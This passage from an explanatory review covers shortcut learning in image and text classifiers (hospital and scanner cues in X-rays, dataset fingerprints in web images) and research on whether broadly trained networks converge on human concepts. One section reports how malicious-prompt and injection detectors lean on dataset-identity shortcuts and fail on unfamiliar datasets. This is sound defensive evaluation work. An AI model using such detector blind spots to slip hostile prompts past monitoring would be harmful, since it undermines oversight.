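The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted disease in the training set, the better the network did on new patients from the same two hospitals, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. All five training sets had the same number of patients from the same hospitals, so they were equally broad by a count of sources, but they differed in whether disease and hospital varied independently. The experiment is good evidence that a link between disease and hospital inflates a network's score at the original hospitals. It is weaker evidence that the link makes a network worse elsewhere. Networks trained on the four unbalanced sets all scored lower in Indiana than the one trained on the balanced set, but the margins of error there are wide.

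### COVID-19 classifiers

The link between source and disease can be even stronger when the disease is new. Developers may take images of patients with the disease from one source and images of everyone else from another, so a classifier can predict the label from any trace of the source. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) write that the way developers collected COVID-19 training data was nearly ideal for learning shortcuts. They found that recent classifiers appeared accurate but relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, and failed at new hospitals.

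The researchers found the cues with methods for explaining a network's output. According to *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, these included generative adversarial networks, which can produce altered versions of a picture to compare with the original.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) searched datasets for shortcuts, using networks designed to detect particular cues. If such a network can separate positive images from negative ones, its cue is a possible shortcut. The researchers found shortcuts based on sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open dataset from the computer science community. They found neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals, even though one of these came from a single site. Careful curation may matter more than the number of sites, at least for these two cues.

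Testing a classifier at another hospital can also fail to reveal a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues warn that good results on external data do not establish that a classifier uses signs of disease, and Zech and colleagues describe how this could happen. Doctors treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, with a chest tube, which is often visible in the patient's X-rays. A network that relies on tubes might do well at every hospital that uses them, yet miss the condition in emergency department patients who have not received one. Adding more hospitals to the training data would not help, because tubes would accompany the diagnosis in all of them.

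### Adding a second scanner

Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, trained networks to detect pneumothorax in PadChest, a large collection of X-rays from one hospital with two scanners. They interviewed a radiology resident, who named the scanner as the main source of diversity in chest X-rays. Training data from both scanners is therefore broader by a practitioner's standard.

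On a test set with pictures from both scanners, a network trained on the whole collection had an AUC of 0.796. Training only on pictures from the Philips scanner gave 0.652, and training only on pictures from the other scanner, made by Imaging Dynamics, gave 0.546. The second scanner therefore seems to help a great deal. But when the researchers tested the networks on each scanner's pictures separately, most of this advantage disappeared:

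| Training pictures | Tested on Philips | Tested on Imaging Dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Both scanners | 0.636 | 0.525 |
| Philips only | 0.607 | 0.666 |

The likely reason is the same as for Mount Sinai and NIH. The two scanners produced about equal numbers of training images, but 270 of the 306 pneumothorax cases came from the Philips scanner. Judging by the test set's case counts, ranking patients by scanner alone would give an AUC of about 0.73, so a network trained on both scanners could get much of its score by recognising the scanner.

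The network did better on Imaging Dynamics pictures when its training data contained none of them. This result rests on only three positive test pictures, so the figures in the last column are very uncertain. However, the network trained on both scanners gave those three much lower probabilities of disease than it gave the other positive cases, as one would expect if it had learned that the disease is rare on that scanner.

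Sourget and colleagues also asked whether measures of diversity could predict which training set would work best. One measure, the Vendi Score, uses the similarities between all pairs of items to estimate the effective number of different items in a collection. When computed with a pretrained image network, the score was higher for the Philips pictures (6.07) than for the whole collection (5.24), although the Philips pictures were the worse training set on the mixed test. Across five training sets, the rankings by most image measures correlated at most 0.4 with the ranking by AUC. The exception was a measure of how far the training pictures lie from a reference set, in this case the test pictures. This fits the finding that CLIP's success with drawings depended on drawings in its training data, since in both cases covering the test situations mattered more than general variety. However, five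 training sets are too few to estimate the correlations precisely.

### Recorded race in X-rays

The hospital and scanner cues are tied to particular places, but some features that people cannot see are predictive across more settings. In 2022, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues reported in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that networks could identify patients' recorded race from X-rays across several datasets, though experts could not. Sourget and colleagues also note that radiologists cannot do this from a chest X-ray.

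The networks also succeeded on the other datasets, which suggests that they learned more than the peculiarities of one hospital and that X-rays contain some pattern with a fairly stable link to recorded race. The fact that people can't see a feature is therefore a poor guide to whether it generalises.

A feature that generalises for one task can be a shortcut for another. A network that diagnoses a disease could use a patient's race to estimate how common the disease is among similar patients, but that frequency may differ at another hospital. Adding hospitals to the training data would weaken this shortcut only if the link between race and diagnosis varied among them. The network could still detect race, and might become better at it.

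### Telling web collections apart

Web image collections cover far more situations than chest X-rays do, and their creators often intend them to be general. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, tested whether a network could still tell three of them apart: YFCC, which comes from Flickr; CC, which contains captioned pictures from across the web; and DataComp, which comes from an archive of web pages. They trained a convolutional network on a million pictures from each. It named the right collection for 84.7% of new pictures, compared with a third for random guessing.

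Twenty machine-learning researchers tried the same task on 100 pictures each. They had no time limit and could browse the labelled training pictures while deciding. Their average accuracy was 45.4%, and only two exceeded 50%.

The task did not require a powerful network, since one with just 7,000 adjustable numbers reached 72.4% accuracy. The networks also could not have succeeded by memorising pictures. When Liu and He divided YFCC at random into three parts and trained networks to tell the parts apart, accuracy on new pictures was no better than guessing. The real collections must therefore differ in ways that recur across pictures.

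These differences also affect other kinds of training. Liu and He trained networks by contrastive learning on six collections, including the three above, and compared their loss on new pictures from each. On every collection, the network trained on that collection had the lowest loss. A network trained on an equal mixture of all six never matched this, but it had the lowest average loss, 1.871 against 1.912 for the best single collection, although it saw no more pictures in total. However, a lower contrastive loss does not necessarily mean better features.

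### Subject matter or traces of resizing

Liu and He suspected that the network might use technical traces, such as those of image compression. When they added noise, blurred the pictures or reduced their resolution, accuracy mostly stayed above 75%. They concluded that such traces were not the main cause of its accuracy.

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, tested different kinds of information separately. They converted every picture into a form that kept only some of its content, then trained a new network to identify which collection each picture came from. Their network scored 82.0% on the original pictures, slightly less than Liu and He's, because they trained it for less time.

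| What the network received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original picture | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only | 79.2% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each point | 73.1% |
| Map of object types | 69.8% |
| One-sentence description | 63.8% |
| Average colour | 48.5% |

A classifier given only the average colour of each picture did slightly better than the people in Liu and He's test, partly because YFCC's pictures are darker than those in the other collections. The collections also differ in subject, with many outdoor scenes with people in YFCC and many digital graphics in DataComp.

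In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue that the high accuracy comes mainly from the pictures' original sizes. A network needs inputs of one size, so researchers resize every picture to, for example, 224 by 224 pixels. Resizing leaves faint traces that depend on the original size, and typical sizes differ between collections.

Saleknia and Sabokrou generated abstract textures with no recognisable content and gave them to networks trained to identify which dataset an image came from. The networks assigned between 75% and 83% of the 100 by 100 pixel textures to DataComp, where images of that size are most common. They assigned between 49% and 57% of the 640 by 640 pixel textures to CC, where that size is common. When the researchers shrank all the training and test photographs to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging them to the final size, accuracy fell from about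 85% to about 70%.

Another of their experiments is harder to interpret. They shrank each picture, enlarged it again and subtracted the original to isolate the effects of resizing. Networks trained on these differences were right 88% to 89% of the time. But shrinking a picture removes fine detail, so the difference also contains the edges and textures of the objects in it.

Saleknia and Sabokrou then tried to measure differences in subject alone. They used an algorithm to sort the pictures into three groups by the similarity of their features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels. The groups matched the three collections for only 47% of the pictures, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the collections hardly differ in subject.

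This conclusion is too strong, because such a program groups pictures by their most prominent similarities. If two collections contain beaches and logos in different proportions, the program will separate beaches from logos, and each group will contain pictures from both collections. The 63.8% accuracy from written descriptions is better evidence about subject matter, since a sentence such as "a dog on a beach" contains little or no trace of resizing. The pictures probably contain both subject-matter cues and traces of resizing, and the networks trained on full pictures seem to use the traces heavily.

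A network's accuracy at recognising a collection is a poor measure of how narrow the collection is. Suppose outdoor scenes make up 70% of the pictures in one collection and 30% in another. A network that checks only whether a scene is outdoors will name the right collection 70% of the time, even though both collections cover both kinds of scene. The results do imply that at most one of the three web collections can be a representative sample of the visual world. They also imply that a model trained on a mixture of collections can often recognise which one a picture came from, and so could keep a shortcut that works only for that collection.

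### Prompt classifiers and unfamiliar datasets

Text datasets can be just as recognisable. Developers of AI systems use classifiers to detect malicious prompts, such as requests for help with a crime or instructions an attacker has hidden in an email. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts and trained simple linear classifiers on the internal activity of language models as they processed the prompts. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could label prompts from these 11 datasets correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from.

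With Llama-3.1-8B as the language model, the AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets. When Fomin instead left one dataset at a time out of training and tested on it, the AUC over all these tests was 0.912. With three other language models, the same change lowered the AUC from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920.

Accuracy on a dataset that was half malicious fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when that dataset was left out of training, but accuracy on another mixed dataset fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The first drop shows that the problem isn't limited to datasets whose examples all have the same label. A drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show that the classifier used a shortcut, because the left-out dataset may contain a type of attack that the others lack.

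To look for shortcuts more directly, Fomin trained a classifier on features from a sparse autoencoder. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ after training on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight when dataset $i$ is left out, the feature's retention is

$$r_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

A feature that keeps its weight whichever dataset is removed has a retention close to 1. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0, which falls to 1.8 without one dataset and to 0.1 without another. Its retention is 0.05, because nearly all its weight depends on the second dataset. A negative retention means that removing a dataset made the feature count as evidence for the opposite answer.

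Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights for Llama-3.1-8B, 14 were shortcuts. Eight of these were active about equally often on malicious and harmless prompts and seem to have mainly identified a dataset. The other six distinguished malicious from harmless prompts overall, but only because of the particular datasets in the mixture. For a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, 22 of the top 50 features were shortcuts.

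These counts depend on the threshold. For Llama, the share of shortcuts rises from 14% at a threshold of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. A feature can also have low retention without being a shortcut. If only one dataset contains attacks hidden in the output of software tools, a feature that correctly detects such attacks will lose its weight when that dataset is left out.

A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the same features with 96.6% accuracy, so the information needed for a shortcut was available. But when Fomin removed the 14 shortcut features, the AUC on left-out datasets fell by only about 0.001, apparently because other features took over their role. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the drop on unfamiliar datasets. Removing the directions in the model's activity that best identified the datasets made the average result slightly worse. Accuracy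 rose by 21 percentage points on one dataset of hidden instructions and fell by 34 on another, which suggests that some information that identifies a dataset also helps identify an attack.

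## Whether broad training leads to human concepts

When broader training data make a shortcut fail, a model may instead rely on a concept that people also use, such as "cow", or on a pattern that works just as well but has no name. Some researchers argue that broad training should favour human concepts because of how the world is organised. Others have compared networks with one another and with people to see how similar their representations are.

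### Summaries of what matters far away

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis. It starts from the observation that most details of a thing have no effect far away from it. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but its rotation angle is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. Let $X$ be the full state of the gear, $Y$ something far away and $f(X)$ the summary. Then

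$$P(Y\mid X)=P(Y\mid f(X)).$$

In words, someone who knows the angle can't predict $Y$ any better by also learning where the atoms are.

The hypothesis has three parts:

1. Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system.
2. Human compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
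3. Convergence: many kinds of learner find and use roughly the same summaries.

Wentworth regards the first two parts as empirical and hopes to prove theorems about convergence. Breadth matters because a learner can only summarise what its data contain. People who have never seen snow have no concept of it, though they would quickly form one if they moved somewhere snowy.

In the strong version of the hypothesis, there is one natural set of concepts, and people and networks should both arrive at it. In the weak version, there is a fairly small set of useful concepts, and different learners use different parts of it. Differences between people favour the weak version. For example, Polynesian sailors navigated with concepts that modern sailors would find hard to follow, although both groups crossed the same ocean. If only the weak version is true, a broadly trained network may use concepts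 that people could learn but do not have yet.

When a learner doesn't have enough memory to store the whole summary, what it can leave out depends on its purposes. A farmer and a picture editor might therefore simplify the same field differently.

### Confused concepts in between

Chris Olah, known for his research on interpreting neural networks, conjectured that as models improve, their concepts become harder to understand, then easier, then harder again. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger models use confused concepts because they lack the capacity to express the ones they need. Concepts become clearer as models approach human ability. Olah thought they would become harder to understand again once models surpass human ability and develop concepts that people lack.

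If he is right, the odd features of many image classifiers are temporary. The share of interpretable features in CoinRun also fell before it rose, but that experiment varied the number of training levels, not the strength of the network. The conjecture is also hard to refute. It does not define where each stage begins, so an unreadable feature could mean that a model is either too weak or too strong.

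### More tasks, fewer representations

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind what we perceive.

One of their arguments concerns the number of tasks. Let $R_i$ be the set of representations that are good enough for task $i$. A representation that is good enough for all of the first $N$ tasks must belong to

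$$R_1\cap R_2\cap\dots\cap R_N.$$

Each new task can shrink the set of representations that work for every task, but can never enlarge it. For example, a representation that contains only the colour of the ground may be enough to tell cows from camels in a narrow collection of images. Adding the task of judging whether the animal is standing or lying down rules out that representation, because the colour of the ground is useless for judging posture.

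The argument depends on how different the tasks are, because a task that every remaining representation can handle rules none of them out. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) similarly suggests, based on a theorem, that convergence depends mainly on how diverse and comprehensive the tasks are, and that together the tasks must span the properties underlying the data.

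More tasks do not necessarily remove shortcuts, however, because they rule out representations that lack needed information but still allow ones that contain extra information. If a third task is to guess the country where the picture was taken, the colour of the ground becomes useful again, and a good representation will contain information about both the ground and the animal. The final layer can still use the ground to label the animal, as the fine-tuned bird classifiers did.

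Huh and colleagues describe two other pressures towards convergence. Larger networks should be better at finding the best solution if there is one, and networks tend to learn simple solutions. But this tendency can also lead a network to learn a shortcut, such as running to the right in CoinRun.

### What the networks would converge on

The researchers also describe one possible endpoint mathematically. They consider contrastive learners that try to tell observations that occur close together in time from observations paired at random. With enough data, the similarity such a learner assigns to observations $a$ and $b$ becomes, up to a constant,

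$$K(a,b)=\ln\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that the two occur close together. Suppose that cows appear 10% of the time and grass 20% of the time. If they were unrelated, they would appear together 2% of the time. If they actually do so 8% of the time, the ratio is 4 and the similarity is 1.39.

Suppose every event in the world produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events share either. The same things then occur together in pictures as in sentences, so a learner trained on pictures and one trained on text learn the same similarities between things. Colours are a real example. Language models arrange colours much as human perception does, and Huh and colleagues got roughly the same arrangement from how colours occur together in CIFAR-10 pictures.

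The assumption is unrealistic, as they acknowledge. A sentence leaves out most of what a picture shows, and no picture fully conveys a sentence such as "I believe in the freedom of speech". If the data are narrow and every cow in the collection appears with grass, the probability of seeing both rises to 10% and the similarity given by the formula rises to 1.61. The learner converges on what occurs together in its data, so two learners whose data have the same gap will agree with each other and both be wrong about the world.

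### What an adaptable agent must have learned

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a theorem that gives more detail about what a model must learn. The theorem concerns an agent that makes one decision, such as a diagnosis, in an environment described by a set of variables. A causal model of this environment specifies which variables directly affect which others, and how likely each value of a variable is given the values of its causes. It can be used to predict what will happen if something from outside changes one of the variables. Correlations alone usually aren't enough to predict this.

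Richens and Everitt consider shifts that change a variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing its value or moving an object. The agent's choices can depend on which shift has occurred. Its regret is how far its average score falls below the best possible average. They prove that if the regret is zero for all such shifts and all random mixtures of them, the agent's choices are enough to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects its score. If the regret is at most a small $\delta$, the choices determine an approximate model that may omit weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to $\delta$.

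The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent bets on whether a field is wet and scores 1 if it is right. The field is wet with an unknown probability $p$, which is greater than one half. An experimenter dries the field with probability $q$, so the chance that it is wet falls to $(1-q)p$. An optimal agent bets on "wet" until this chance drops below one half. If it switches at $q^*$, then

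$$p=\frac{1}{2(1-q^*)}.$$

For instance, a switch at $q^*=0.375$ means that $p=0.8$. The experimenter can repeat this with and without rain to learn how the wetness depends on the rain, just by watching the bets.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not change the environment. This covers classification but not CoinRun, where the agent moves through the level. Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended to such cases.
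- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment, so that there is something to adapt to.
- The agent copes with shifts in every variable of the environment, including ones it cannot observe. None of the experiments described so far tested anything close to this.
- The environment is not one of a few finely balanced exceptions, such as one where a variable affects only the spread of the score and not its average.

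An agent that meets these conditions can't depend on a shortcut that one of the shifts would break. If it recognised cows by the grass, its regret would rise when someone changed the grass. The theorem proves that the agent's policy contains the same information as a causal model, but it does not prove that the agent's concepts are human or that some part of the network stands for rain. The variables also come from whoever describes the environment. If researchers describe a field in terms of rain and wetness, they will reconstruct a model in those terms, even if the network divides the field up differently.

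The theorem also assumes an agent that already adapts well and does not show that broad training produces one. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can learn a causal model only if its training data identify it. If two variables always change together in the data, more examples may not reveal which one affects the other.

### Features that networks share and people lack

Non-robust features look like a counterexample to the natural abstraction hypothesis, because different networks converge on them even though they aren't human concepts. Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks of different designs learn similar faint patterns from the same pictures, but people hardly respond to these patterns.

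One reply is that the patterns come from narrow data. The networks saw small still pictures and only had to sort them into a few classes, while people see moving scenes and use their eyes for many purposes. Li and colleagues found that non-robust features were much less useful for other kinds of learning, which supports this reply. But broader data would probably weaken only some of these patterns, since others seem to be small parts of real objects.

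The networks that identify patients' recorded race from X-rays are harder to explain this way because they succeeded on several datasets. People might learn to see the pattern if someone pointed it out, but that would be consistent with only the weak version of the hypothesis, since people do not use the pattern now.

Human concepts may also reflect the limits of human attention and memory. If these limits explain why people failed to learn the segment colours of the invented objects, there is no reason to expect a network without them to ignore such features, however broad its training. Broad training might therefore give a network most human concepts along with many others, and the ones it relies on would still depend on the task.

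### A shared world or shared pictures

Networks might also converge because they learn from the same human-made material. People choose what to photograph, usually place it near the centre, and describe it in their own words. Two networks trained on such pictures might form the same concept of a dog because the photographers share it, rather than because any learner would arrive at it. Huh and colleagues mention a related bias among researchers, who often try to build systems that resemble people and may abandon designs that do not.

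Human-made data may be a good way to teach a model human concepts, so using it is hardly a problem for someone who wants to know whether a model trained on web data will have them. But it weakens the evidence that very different learners would converge. Recordings that nobody composed or captioned, such as those from unattended cameras, would test that claim better.

### Counting shared neighbours

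To compare two networks, researchers can't simply match up their units, because each network arranges its features differently. They can compare which inputs each network treats as similar. Huh and colleagues used a measure called mutual nearest neighbours. For each of $n$ inputs, it finds the $k$ most similar other inputs according to each network and calculates the share that appears on both lists:

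$$s_i=\frac{|\mathcal N_k^{A}(i)\cap\mathcal N_k^{B}(i)|}{k}.$$

The score is the fraction of neighbours that the networks share, averaged over all inputs. If a photograph of a cow has ten neighbours in each network and four of them are the same, it contributes 0.4 to the average.

The measure can also compare an image network with a language model if each picture has a caption. It takes the picture's neighbours in the image network and the caption's neighbours in the language model, then counts the picture–caption pairs that appear in both lists.

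Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks with different designs, training data and objectives. Networks that did well on more of the roughly 19 standard visual tasks tested were more similar to one another than weaker networks were.

Huh and colleagues then compared image networks with language models, using 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the image networks. But the agreement score reached only 0.16, meaning that fewer than two neighbours in ten were the same. They leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference.

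CLIP agreed with the language models more than the other image networks did, as one would expect from its training on captions. This agreement fell after fine-tuning on ImageNet. The drop may have come from ImageNet's narrower range of pictures, or from the switch from captions to class labels.

### Scores that rise with a network's size

Some measures of similarity between networks' representations go up with network size even when the representations are unrelated. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two reasons, one of which is width, the number of dimensions in a representation. Many measures compare all the similarities in one representation with all those in another, and two unrelated representations match to some extent by chance. With $d$ dimensions and $n$ inputs, the score expected by chance is roughly $d/n$ as long as $d$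 is much smaller than $n$. For 1,000 inputs, unrelated networks would score about 0.05 with 50 dimensions and about 0.1 with 100.

The other reason is depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 chances of a lucky match, and two 48-layer networks give 2,304.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and repeated the whole comparison many times. This gives a threshold $\tau$ that unrelated data would exceed only 5% of the time. The corrected score is

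$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.25, for example, becomes 0.07.

They applied the correction to 204 pairs of image and language models. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the language models' ability before and after the correction. The first two measures depend on the whole arrangement of inputs, while mutual nearest neighbours depends only on which inputs are close together.

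| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart the inputs are. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. It is a weaker claim than the Platonic representation hypothesis, since networks with identical distances would also have identical neighbours.

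### From a thousand captions to fifteen million

Whether two inputs count as neighbours depends on what else is in the collection. Among 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be any other vehicle. Among millions, the closest match may be a car in the same pose for an image network and a caption about the same make of car for a language model, and both are sensible matches.

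Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested how much this matters by comparing the image network DINOv2 with a language model. They started from the same 1,024 pictures and captions but searched for neighbours in larger collections.

| Collection searched | Ten nearest neighbours | Single nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 pairs | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million pairs | 0.008 | 0.001 |

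With the large collection, the two models shared fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. This is far more than chance would produce, but Koepke and colleagues argue that identical representations would agree at every level of detail. They also found that the advantage of better language models was much weaker in a collection of a million pairs, and that it levelled off for recent models even in the original test.

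*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the drop is at least partly an effect of scale. Ten neighbours are about 1% of 1,024 inputs but less than 0.0001% of 15 million, so the larger test requires much finer agreement. Koepke and colleagues' own results support this, since agreement stayed stable when they always counted the nearest 1%. But agreement between pairs of image networks remained stable in the larger collection, which shows that finer agreement is possible. The low score therefore reflects a real difference between the image network and the language model.

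Gröger and colleagues drew neighbours from the set of 1,024 pairs, so by the same reasoning, the agreement that survived their correction is about broad kinds of thing. Koepke and colleagues found that image and language models agree about such categories almost as well as two models of the same type do, but organise the details within a category differently. Richer captions did not close this gap, although Huh and colleagues had found that denser captions raised agreement in their smaller test.

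*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that similarity also depends on the inputs chosen for the comparison, and that researchers disagree on what the representations are converging to.

### Picking the odd one out

Two networks can agree with each other and still differ from people. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and chooses the one that fits least well with the others. A network isn't given this instruction, so researchers measure the similarity of each pair and count the picture outside the most similar pair as the network's answer.

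Suppose the pictures show a cow, a horse and a tractor. If a network gives the cow and the horse a similarity of 0.8 and the other two pairs 0.3 and 0.4, it picks the tractor as the odd one out, as most people would. If the cow and the tractor stand in the same kind of field and the network gives that pair 0.9, it picks the horse. Over many sets of three, how often a network agrees with people shows whether it groups things as they do. Random guessing would agree a third of the time.

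Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2023) used this task in *Human alignment of neural network representations*. A network's training data and objective affected its agreement with people much more than its size and architecture did, which made almost no difference. Networks represented some human concepts well, such as food and animals, but not others, such as royal or sports-related objects.

The training data in such comparisons differ in size, subject and labels as well as in breadth, so the result does not establish that breadth was the cause. It is evidence against the idea that larger networks become more human-like when trained on the same data. The researchers also found that a simple linear transformation, fitted to one set of human judgements, improved agreement with two others. Apparently the networks already contained much of the information but weighted it differently from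 people.

A follow-up in *Nature*, *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025), used human judgements to change the networks themselves. The researchers trained a teacher model to imitate people's choices, then fine-tuned existing image models to match the teacher's measures of similarity between images. The fine-tuned models agreed better with people and performed better on unfamiliar data. The original models had already been trained on large general collections, so that training had not been enough to organise their concepts as people do.

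### Accuracy and human-like attention

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared the parts of a picture that a network relies on with the parts that people rely on. Among 84 networks trained on ImageNet, the most accurate had become less like people in which parts they relied on.

This contradicts the simple view that networks always become more like humans as they improve. It is weaker evidence about broad training, because a network can become more accurate on ImageNet by making better use of patterns peculiar to ImageNet. Huh and colleagues measured ability across many tasks, and they expect convergence only in systems that perform well on many tasks. They accept that a system built for one purpose may perform best by using shortcuts.

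### Comparisons with the brain

Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, compared 14 convolutional networks with brain scans of people looking at objects such as cars, cats and chairs. They calculated how different the responses to each pair of categories were in each visual area of the brain and in layers of each network, then correlated the brain's differences with the networks'. They counted a network as fully capturing a brain area if it matched people's responses as well as people matched one another.

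Several networks fully captured the early visual areas, which respond to simple properties such as edges. No network fully captured the higher areas, which process whole objects, and the networks generally did worse with artificial objects than with real ones. The three experiments had only six to ten participants each, but the result was similar across architectures. Training a network on Stylized-ImageNet, which makes texture less useful, did not remove the difference.

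All these networks learned from ImageNet or a version of it, and the study predates most broadly trained models. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) cites later work by Hosseini and colleagues that linked the similarity between networks to how well those networks predict brain responses. If that link holds generally, features that networks share with each other are also more likely to be shared with people.

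### Concepts inside a broadly trained model

A similarity score does not show which concepts a model has. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in DINOv2, a model trained on a very large collection of unlabeled pictures. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activity into 32,000 features and examined which ones were useful for different tasks.

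Some of the model's features resembled those in human vision. The model judged distance from perspective lines, shadows and changes in texture, as people do, although nobody had trained it on depth. Other features followed the outlines of objects.

Classification also relied on features that are harder to name. For each ImageNet class, two features tended to dominate. One was active on the object, such as a rabbit. The other was active everywhere except on the rabbit, but only when the picture contained one. Fel and colleagues call features of the second kind "Elsewhere" concepts and suggest that they may help the model when part of the object is hidden. A person can understand such a feature once someone explains it, but it doesn't correspond to any everyday concept. Maps of where it is active also make it look like a background detector, so they can mislead researchers about what a model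 uses.

DINOv2 also had features for motion blur and wide-angle lens distortion. A later classifier could use these as shortcuts if one kind of camera happened to be associated with one label. Broad training had given the model some human-like features without removing information that people would ignore. The study examined only one model, so it can't show which of these features a narrower training set would have produced.

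### Varying breadth alone

None of these comparisons with people or between networks varies breadth alone. Huh and colleagues' networks differ in design, objective and amount of data, and the networks in the brain study nearly all learned from the same pictures. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses the Platonic hypothesis to predict that models trained on a broader set of tasks should match brain data more closely. But testing this on existing models would have the same problem, because models trained on more tasks are often also larger and trained on more data.

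The CoinRun experiment came closer to isolating the effect of breadth because it varied only the number of levels, but its only measure of human concepts was two raters' judgement.

The odd-one-out task could show whether broader training sets make image models' similarities more human, and suitable models may already exist. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP with and without drawings, and Wen and colleagues changed the variety within each class, each keeping the training set size fixed. A difference between the CLIP models would need careful interpretation, because people make drawings to emphasise what matters to them. A model trained with drawings might become more human-like by learning from those choices rather than from data that covers more of the world.
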